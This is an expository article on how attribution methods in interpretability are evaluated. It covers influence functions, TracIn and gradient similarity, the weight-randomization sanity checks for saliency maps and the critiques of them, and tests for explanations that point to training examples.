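# Sanity checks, ground truth and practical tasks: how to evaluate attribution methods in interpretability

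## What attribution methods claim, and three ways to check them

An attribution method scores how important each candidate cause is to a machine learning model's output. The candidate causes may be parts of the input (such as pixels or words), training examples, or components inside the model. Researchers use these scores because a neural network computes its output from millions or billions of learned numbers, called parameters, and reading them directly explains almost nothing.

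Attribution to inputs developed in explainable AI, attribution to training data in data-centric AI, and attribution to components in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the three communities mostly use the same techniques: altering something and observing the output, computing gradients, or fitting a simple linear model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that different methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction, so users need a way to tell which to believe.

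### What the scores look like

Feature attribution gives a score to each part of a model's input. Suppose a model rates the film review "a dull film with a fine cast" as negative. A feature attribution might give "dull" a score of −0.8, "fine" a score of +0.3 and every other word a score near zero. This is a claim that the model's rating depended mostly on "dull" and that "fine" pushed it toward positive. For images, researchers display the scores as a picture called a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores.

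Training data attribution scores each training example. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the explanation of a single prediction is a list of 50,000 scores, one per training image. A high score is a claim about the model's history, that training on this image did much to bring the prediction about. Such claims can be surprising. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and found training images of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7.

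Component attribution scores each internal part of a model, such as a neuron, a layer or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text). A common technique is activation patching. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on a similar sentence about the Colosseum, copies one head's activations (its intermediate numbers) from that run into the Eiffel Tower run, and records how far the model's score for "Paris" falls. If it falls from 9 to 4, the head's attribution is 5, which is a claim that the answer depends on information the head carries.

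### Three meanings of "important"

Even in a model that anyone can read, "importance" has more than one meaning. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

Suppose an investor puts 2,000 into the first investment and 150 into the second, and the model predicts 3,600. For each investment, we can ask how much the prediction would change per extra unit invested (sensitivity), how much of the 3,600 comes from it (contribution), or how far the prediction would fall without it (effect of removal). Measuring the effect of removal requires a replacement value for the missing input. We can use the amount an average investor puts in, say 1,800 for the first investment and 50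 for the second.

| Meaning of importance | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution | 2,100 | 1,500 |
| Effect of removal | 210 | 1,000 |

The first investment ranks higher by contribution but lower by sensitivity and by the effect of removal. All of these numbers are correct. If the replacement value were zero, the effect of removal would equal the contribution, so the choice of what counts as "missing" can reverse the ranking. A method that reports sensitivity would therefore score lower on a test that measures removal, even if it computes sensitivity exactly.

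For a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to an input measures sensitivity, and the gradient multiplied by the input roughly measures contribution. Occlusion measures removal by covering part of the input and running the network again. Because networks are not linear, the gradient can also miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives the input no importance, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. The paper proposes Integrated Gradients, which avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a replacement value to the actual input. The scores then add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path.

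### The main methods

The plain input gradient is the oldest way of making saliency maps for deep image classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel and takes its absolute value. For colour images, it uses the largest absolute value across the colour channels. Bright pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. The whole map requires only one backward pass through the network.

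Methods that attribute predictions to training data mostly start from another gradient, that of the loss with respect to the parameters. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example, and training lowers it by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient. If the gradients of a training example and a test example point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers the loss on the other. The *gradient dot product* scores this agreement by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. The score also depends on the lengths of the gradients, so a training example with an unusually long gradient can score high for many test examples. The *gradient cosine* divides the dot product by both lengths, so it measures only the agreement in direction.

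TracIn extends the dot product over the course of training. In the ideal version, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) define in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, the influence of a training example is the total drop in the test example's loss over all the steps that used it. These influences add up exactly to the whole drop in loss between the start and the end of training. Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version uses a handful of saved copies of the model, its checkpoints:

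TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, z′)

Here z is the training example, z′ the test example, wᵢ the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ the training step size at that stage. Training examples with positive scores, which reduced the loss, are called proponents, and those with negative scores are called opponents. With a single checkpoint, the formula is the gradient dot product times a constant.

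Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought over from robust statistics, estimate something else: how the test loss would change if the model had never had the training example. The score is the test gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient, with a minus sign:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Roughly, it describes how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move in each direction from their trained values. Its inverse gives more influence to an example that pushes the parameters in directions where the loss rises slowly. The formula gives the effect on test loss of a tiny increase in the example's weight, so a negative score marks a helpful example. In a training set of n examples, leaving one out changes its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I/n. Koh and Liang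 checked this on handwritten digits with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. For one test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest scores and retrained the model without each one in turn. The actual changes in test loss closely matched the predicted ones.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the Hessian has an inverse. Neither assumption usually holds for deep networks, and Barez and colleagues report that the original form performs poorly in practice. Later versions replace the Hessian with a better-behaved matrix, which changes what the scores estimate. They now estimate how the model would respond to removing the example if it also had to stay close to its original parameters and predictions, rather than the effect of simply retraining without the example.

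TracIn and influence functions can disagree without either being wrong. If a training set contains two copies of a photograph, removing just one has almost no effect, so each copy's leave-one-out effect is near zero. TracIn credits both because the model trained on both. Pruthi and colleagues count this in favour of TracIn, which seems right for finding out what the model learned from, but less so for predicting the effect of deleting one copy.

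*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the trained network with a linear approximation built from its gradients, which it compresses by random projection. It then computes leave-one-out scores in this simpler model, where there is a good formula for them, and averages the results over several trained networks.

### Ground truth, tasks and heuristics

Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) present *quanda*, a software toolkit for evaluating training data attribution, and sort its tests into ground truth metrics, downstream task evaluations and heuristics. These three categories also suit the other kinds of attribution.

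A ground truth evaluation compares the scores with a correct answer. That answer is usually unknown, since nobody has a list of the pixels a network relied on. A researcher therefore has to build a model or dataset with a known answer, or measure the answer by intervention. For training data, the natural intervention is to retrain without the example, but doing this for each image in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 training runs. The results would also be noisy, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. According to the documentation of quanda, this kind of noise dominates the measured effects in practical deep learning. The linear datamodeling score leaves out many examples at once, which requires less computation but does not eliminate the noise.

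Downstream task evaluation judges attribution scores by how useful they are for a practical task, without comparing them to a true answer. In the most common version, researchers deliberately mislabel some training examples and check how many of them rank near the top when sorted by score. Success is easy to count, but it is less clear what it shows about the model, because other methods can find wrong labels without using influence, as Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge. Park and colleagues add that results may depend too much on the details of one task to carry over to another.

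A heuristic tests whether an attribution has a property that a sound attribution should have, without comparing it to a correct answer. For example, an explanation of a trained model should change when the model's parameters are replaced with random numbers. Heuristics are popular because many need no retraining or labels. A sanity check is a heuristic meant as a minimum requirement. Failing it counts against a method, but a method that passes may still give wrong attributions.

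### Faithful or merely convincing

Zhang and colleagues also mention asking people to judge attributions, and write that human evaluation can in many cases be a gold standard. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reject it for judging faithfulness, which is what matters most here. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

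An explanation can also be useful without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

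Tests based on human labels can look objective while rewarding explanations for being plausible rather than faithful. Simonyan and colleagues expected bright pixels to fall on the object in the picture, and used their saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. They missed on 46.4% of images with five guesses allowed, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system, unlike theirs, was trained on correct boxes. That is a respectable result for finding objects, but a faithful map could do badly on the same test. A classifier might recognise ships by the water around them, and a faithful map of that classifier would highlight the water and score badly. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human-provided labels in tests of faithfulness. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation is simpler than the model and some input will always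 expose a mismatch. They think it is more useful to know how faithful a method is on which models and inputs.

The tests themselves must also be valid and reliable. A test is valid if it measures the property it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results when someone repeats it or changes an arbitrary setting. A test can easily have one quality without the other. A survey of which saliency maps people prefer could return the same ranking every time and still be invalid as a test of faithfulness. Leave-one-out retraining measures exactly what influence functions are meant to estimate, but it may give a different result with a different random seed. In the framework of Barez and colleagues, the closest counterparts to validity and reliability are attribution faithfulness (the match between scores and the measured effects of interventions) and stability (the agreement of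 findings across random seeds, settings and paraphrases of the input).

Both kinds of agreement need a number, and the usual choice is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. To compute it for n items without ties, rank the items by each set of numbers, take the difference d between each item's two ranks, and work out

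ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a method gives four training examples scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and retraining shows that their true effects are 30, 2, 3 and 1. The two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two examples, so Σd² is 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For the two investments above, the rank correlation between sensitivity and contribution is −1, although both sets of numbers are correct.

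Spearman correlation uses only the order of the values, so it can compare scores and effects in different units, but it doesn't detect errors of size. If the true effect of the top example had been 3,000 instead of 30, the correlation would still be 0.8. When a method's scores are meant to estimate actual effects, Barez and colleagues also measure the average gap between scores and effects.

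## Randomizing the model's weights

A neural network starts training with random weights, and everything it learns ends up in their final values. An explanation of what the network learned should change if researchers replace those values with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test based on this reasoning and reported that some widely used saliency methods fail it. The test takes little compute and still appears in papers that propose new methods. But whether a method passes also depends on the images, on which layers get random weights and on how researchers compare the maps.

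### The 2018 test

A researcher computes a saliency map for an image, gives the model random weights, computes the map for the same image again, and measures how similar the two maps are. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give new attribution scores and the gradient method passes the test. A method that produces nearly the same map both times can't help anyone debug the model, since it would produce that map even for a model that had learned nothing.

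Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in three ways. Full randomization replaces all of them at once. Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and works down towards the input, with a new map made at each step. Layer-by-layer randomization replaces the weights of a single layer and leaves the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. The largest model in the main experiments was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and the cascade through it took 17 steps. The researchers also tested small networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST).

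A companion test randomizes the labels instead. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It could only do this by memorizing them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method gives the same maps for both networks, it can't explain how images relate to labels. For example, they say that if a network were trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, an explanation that stayed the same would have nothing to do with the correct diagnosis.

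The researchers compared maps using four measures. Two were Spearman correlations, one with the signs of the scores and one with their absolute values. The other two were designed for pictures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and the last measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each part of a picture. To calibrate the measures, the researchers compared real saliency maps with random noise, and all four results were very close to zero.

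| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the class score to each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients | Passed |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Gradient, or averaged gradient, multiplied by the input | Signs changed, outlines stayed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
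| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Failed |

In one example, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for a copy with completely random weights. The choice of similarity measure mattered even in these first results. Grad-CAM passed overall, but by SSIM its ImageNet maps stayed about as similar to the originals after randomization as those of the two methods that failed.

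### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. This is partly because objects have outlines. If a network labels an image "bird" and the picture beside it shows the outline of a bird, a viewer easily concludes that the network relied on the bird.

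Untrained networks can also detect edges. The researchers analysed a network that slides one small filter over the image, sets negative results to zero (an operation called ReLU) and adds up the rest. For a one-dimensional version, take a long row of pixels whose brightness drops from 5 to 1:

… 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 …

Suppose the filter adds each pixel to its right-hand neighbour and subtracts its left-hand neighbour. The result is positive everywhere except at the first dark pixel, where it is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, so ReLU switches that one position off. The gradient of the total with respect to each pixel is then

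… 1, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 1 …

The gradient is constant in the uniform regions, because neighbouring positions there are all on or all off, and changes only near the edge, where the pattern is different. The filter is untrained, so the outline comes from the image and the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, and note that such a map could still be informative about the architecture.

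Multiplying the gradient by the input also produces outlines. The black background of an MNIST image has a value of zero, so the scores are zero everywhere except on the digit, and even random gradients would produce a picture of the digit.

### Signs, black pixels and similarity measures

The dispute began before the main paper came out. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about ...*, attributing the result for their method to two choices in the analysis.

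One choice was to use absolute values. Suppose four pixels have scores of 0.9, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 from the trained model and −0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 from the randomized one. The Spearman correlation is −0.4 if the signs are kept, but 1 with absolute values, because the rankings are then identical. The other choice was to include the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. When black is the replacement value, Integrated Gradients gives these pixels a score of zero for any network, and the shared zeros push the correlation towards 1.

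When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of the absolute values fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer had random weights. It couldn't fall much further, because two sets of random gradients, each multiplied by the same image, still have an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero. They wrote that this doesn't show the explanations are trustworthy, only that the experiment hadn't shown them to be untrustworthy.

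The main paper reported results with and without signs, and there is now little disagreement about the numbers. Their meaning depends on who uses the scores. A program that reads signed scores gets different information from the trained network and the random one, but a person looking at unsigned maps sees the same digit in both and may well mistake the random network's map for a real explanation.

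In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the input by running Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. On Inception, leaving it out roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps, but the Spearman correlation fell close to zero for both versions once the last layer had random weights. For a language model that classified film reviews, both versions' maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized. A word's score is a sum over many internal numbers, whose positive and negative values tend to cancel, so little of the input's pattern survives. The researchers recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

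Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that as they randomized more of Inception's layers, the scores became much worse at predicting how the output responds to small changes in the input. The error measure for ordinary Integrated Gradients rose from 2.8 for the trained model to 12.7 million partway through the randomization. They suspect that the random weights made the network's function rougher and its gradients noisier, and warn that this depends on how the weights are initialized. They used Xavier initialization, which adjusts the spread of the random weights to the size of each layer. Some of the change in a map may therefore come from noisy gradients rather than from the loss of what the network learned. This hasn't been shown to change whether a method passes the check, and Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with normally and uniformly distributed weights.

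Recent papers show that the measures can give very different results for the same maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the output score back through the network and divide each neuron's share among its inputs. After the last three layers of an image classifier were randomized, the Spearman correlation was about 1.00 and HOG about 0.99. These values look like a clear failure, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after full randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their rank correlation was negative and the overlap between their top tenths was 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor choice here because it is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values.

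The result can also depend on how the change is scored. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers and defines the change as 1 minus the absolute correlation, so a map in which every score had switched sign would count as unchanged.

### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that even a perfect method can produce similar maps for a trained and an untrained network. An MNIST image contains only a digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, while the trained network responds to it because the task requires it. The correct map highlights the digit in both cases. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the test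 uses.

They therefore built tasks on which a trained and an untrained network should attend to different things. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST images and trained one model to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Both models reached 99% accuracy. In another, they combined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always the object from one group of five classes, which in this example was the espresso. After training, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, but with random weights it highlighted both photographs. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, now passed, as did the plain gradient.

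This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights in general. It is less useful to someone explaining an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, where the maps from trained and untrained networks may still look the same. The comparison also relies on judging example maps by eye. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map should depend on the model, but worry more broadly that a carefully controlled version of the test may be too easy to pass, and so give no reason to prefer one method over another.

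Whether a method passes the test depends on the model as well as the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the same variant of guided backpropagation to several detectors, which are models that locate and name objects, and reported that it failed on one of them.

### What top-down randomization leaves intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that ranked attribution methods differently. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the prediction fell. On this test, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. But when they ranked the methods by how much their maps changed under cascading randomization,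 guided backpropagation did worse than all three of those methods.

One reason for the conflict is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of corresponding patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps get low similarity scores partly for a reason that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

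The other reason is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should give the lake a low score before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues found this pattern in VGG-16, another image classifier, when they kept the first 12 layers and randomized the rest. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows a related effect in maps of a sea lion, where the object's structure disappears early in the cascade and the edges disappear later. The paper counts this gradual change in its method's favour.

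Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to survive. Binder and colleagues proved this for a single neuron with random weights. If one group of its inputs is at least five times as strong as another group of equal size, then by their formula the weak group has at most about a 6% chance of making the larger positive contribution. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, whatever the random weights above that layer.

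Some architectures let information bypass the random layer. ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When the researchers randomized one late layer of a ResNet, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The model's output had barely changed, so a faithful explanation shouldn't have changed much either.

The result of randomizing a single layer is hard to interpret without checking whether the model's output changed. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports three versions of the randomization test for one method. At the fourth layer, the rank correlation was 0.02 when the randomization ran from the top down, −0.18 when it ran from the bottom up and 0.92 when only one layer was randomized. The 0.92 could mean that the method is insensitive to this layer's weights, or that the model's output hardly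 depends on them.

Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but they advise using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has some effect, and never to rank the methods that pass. They admit that blurring parts of an image is also an imperfect test, because it creates unnatural images and the results depend on how the image is changed, but it at least tests explanations of the trained model.

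### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the test. One, the smooth version, reduces noise by computing maps for 50 copies of the image, each with small random changes, and averaging them before the comparison. It also randomizes the network from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods lost some of their advantage under this version. On VGG-16, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34. Hedström and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the noise may be a real property of a method, and that users will get the noisy map rather than the average.

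The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The test result is the relative rise in entropy after full randomization. For example, if 90% of the pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.325. If the split becomes 50–50, the entropy is 0.693 and the result is (0.693 − 0.325)/0.325, or about 1.13.

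This version reverses the 2018 order, ranking guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. It also ranks random scores lower than the original test does, although they still sometimes narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP. But a histogram doesn't record where pixels are. If randomization moved all the bright pixels from a dog to the sky, the entropy would stay the same and the method would score zero, even though the map had changed completely.

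Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are by checking whether their results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. In all 16 combinations of model, dataset and methods, at least one of the new versions scored higher than the original. But many of the differences were small, and no average score exceeded 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every saliency method's output changed somewhat when the weights were randomized, so all of the methods passed the yes-or-no test.

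*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes comparing the calculations behind the maps. It represents a method's backward pass as a probability distribution over routes through the network, and measures the distance between the distributions for the trained and randomized models. On a vision transformer, one method's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after full randomization, although its routes had changed about as much as they would between two random networks. The calculation therefore depends on the weights, but much of that dependence is lost by the time the result becomes a map. The paper accepts that the map still fails the randomization test, and someone who sees only the map gains nothing from the change in routes.

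### What a pass or a fail means

Failing the test means that the method gave similar maps for two different models, at least for the images, type of randomization and similarity measure used. If the second model was fully random and the measure reflects how people use the map, the map is poor evidence of what the trained model learned. The map may still happen to be correct, as when it highlights the lone digit in an MNIST image. One failure also doesn't show that the method ignores the weights on every task. If only some layers were randomized, the evaluator also needs to check that the model's behaviour changed.

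Passing this test shows only that the weights affect the scores in some way. A hypothetical method called WeightNoise could pass without using the image or the prediction. It adds up all the weights in the model, uses the total to seed a random number generator, and gives each pixel a random score. The map is always the same for the same model, but it changes when the weights are randomized.

WeightNoise would do extremely well on the original test, because changing a single layer changes the seed and therefore every score. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the correlation between the old and new maps would usually be within 0.01 of zero. It would pass the shuffled-label test too, because training on different labels produces different weights. The smooth version would also fail to detect the problem, since all 50 altered copies of the image would get the same map. The efficient version would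 give WeightNoise a score near zero, but a small change to the method would fix that. It could give most pixels the same score when the model is confident and spread the scores out when the model is less confident. A random model is usually less confident, so the entropy would rise.

Researchers can also design real methods with the test in mind. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a method whose map goes almost blank when only the final layer has random weights. The method clearly passes, but passing alone doesn't show that its map of the trained model highlights the right pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, calls the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient.

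The same reasoning applies beyond saliency maps, including to explanations that consist of training examples. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It warns that many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and argues for testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. Comparison with a random network tests only one alternative, that the model has learned nothing. If a classifier might be recognising ships by the water around them, the useful comparison is between a trained model that relies on hulls and one that relies on water.

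## Minimal requirements for explanations by training example

A model's decision to label a photograph "cat" can be explained by showing a similar training image of a cat. In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared methods for choosing that image. They borrowed the comparison with a randomized model and added two tests of which example a method picks. They regard all three tests as minimal requirements and advise against using a method for this kind of explanation if it fails any of them. Later evaluations have adopted the two new tests, but a training example can strongly influence a prediction without resembling the test image.

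### The three tests

For each test item, an attribution method ranks all the training examples by score. The randomization test compares this ranking with the one the method gives for a model with random weights. The Spearman correlation between the two should be close to zero.

The identical class test applies only to the top example, which must belong to the class the model predicts for the test item. For example, a method fails if its top example for the prediction "cat" is a picture of a dog.

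For the identical subclass test, researchers randomly divide a dataset's classes between two new classes, A and B, and train a model on the new labels only. Cats, frogs and trucks might all end up in A. To pass, a method that explains why the model puts a cat in A must pick another cat from the training data, even though frogs have the same label. The test uses only items that the model classifies correctly.

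Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two of short texts and two of tables. They trained logistic regression and at least one neural network on each dataset. The models had between a few dozen and 2.2 million parameters. They drew 500 test items, scored every training example, and repeated the procedure ten times. Of the 14 methods, nine measure the similarity between two inputs or between the model's hidden activations for them. The other five use gradients. One is influence functions, with the minus sign left out so that a high score marks a helpful example. The Fisher kernel replaces the Hessian in that formula with a related matrix, and relative influence turns the influence score into a cosine.

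| Method | Randomized model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
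| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The numbers are success rates, averaged over datasets and models. Picking training examples at random would give about 0.17 on the class test if all classes were the same size, so the Fisher kernel did little better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, influence functions scored 0.09 and 0.10, no better than guessing.

Gradient cosine did best on both class tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. But its average on the subclass test combines scores ranging from 0.98 on MNIST to 0.39 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of all hidden layers scored higher with both neural networks. A stricter version of the tests requires all of the top ten examples to match. With the smaller of those two networks, gradient cosine passed the stricter class test for 92% of images, but the stricter subclass test for only 1%.

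The distance between inputs doesn't use the model, so its ranking of training examples doesn't change in the randomization test. It still beat influence functions on both class tests. On MNIST, the nearest training image usually shows the same digit, because two handwritten 3s share many pixels.

The verdicts on randomization are less clear-cut than they look in the table. Hanawa and colleagues failed the cosine of all hidden layers because its correlation was above 0.7 on some datasets, but they passed the cosine of the last hidden layer, whose correlation reached 0.60 on one of them. All five gradient methods, by contrast, had correlations within 0.08 of zero on every dataset.

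### Why long gradients come out on top

Influence functions, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product all have the form of a dot product between two vectors, one for the test item and one for the training example. For the gradient dot product, the vector φ is the gradient itself. For influence functions, it is the gradient multiplied by H^(−1/2). In each case,

score = ‖φ(test)‖ · ‖φ(train)‖ · cos(φ(test), φ(train))

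where ‖φ‖ is the length of the vector. The length of the test vector is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends on the other two factors. Suppose the test image is a cat. A training image of a cat has a vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the test image, and an odd picture of a truck has length 50 and a cosine of 0.05. The cat gets 0.9 and the truck 2.5. The truck would outrank this cat for any test image with which its cosine was above 0.02.

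On CIFAR-10, the three dot-product methods picked almost only the very few training images with extremely long vectors. They chose the same few images for many test images, whatever their class.

In logistic regression, the gradient for an example is its input x multiplied by its residual r, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. With three classes, if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the others 0.005 each, the residual is (−0.01, 0.005, 0.005), with a length of about 0.012. If it gives the correct class 0.01 and one wrong class 0.99, the residual is (−0.99, 0.99, 0), with a length of 1.4. For inputs of equal length, the second gradient is more than a hundred times as long. Long gradients therefore tend to belong to examples that the model fits badly, such as atypical or mislabelled ones.

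Gradient cosine divides out the lengths. For logistic regression, it becomes

cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

The first factor explains the near-perfect class score. A residual is negative (or zero) for the example's own class and positive (or zero) for every other class. The residuals of two examples with the same label therefore have the same signs, so their cosine can't be negative, while it often is negative when the labels differ. For instance, the residual (−0.2, 0.15, 0.05) has a cosine of 0.92 with (−0.1, 0.04, 0.06), which comes from the same class, and −0.88 with (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), which comes from a different class.

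This argument holds for any weights, trained or random, which makes the class score less impressive. On CIFAR-10, logistic regression classified only 35% of images correctly, but gradient cosine still scored a perfect 1.00 on the class test. The gradient depends on the label through the loss, so the method can match labels even if the model has learned little.

The residuals alone do no better than chance on the subclass test, because the model never gets the subclass labels. In logistic regression, the rest of the score comes from cos(x, x′), the similarity between inputs. In a deep network the gradient also reflects the hidden layers, and Hanawa and colleagues conjecture that the method needs the whole gradient to work well.

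Dividing out the vector lengths raised the Fisher kernel's average on the class test from 0.23 to about 0.96, and that of influence functions from 0.37 to 0.78. But on CIFAR-10, influence functions improved only from about 0.10 to 0.12, so long vectors can't be the whole reason they fail there.

### Must an influential example look similar?

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example, and the most influential example need not come from the same class as the test image. Removing a strange image with a misleading label may shift the model's predictions for many cats, dogs and trucks, while removing one ordinary cat from a training set with hundreds of them may change very little, since the model can learn the same thing from the others. If so, a method that ranks the strange image first for all of those test images is right, but it will fail the class test for most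 of them.

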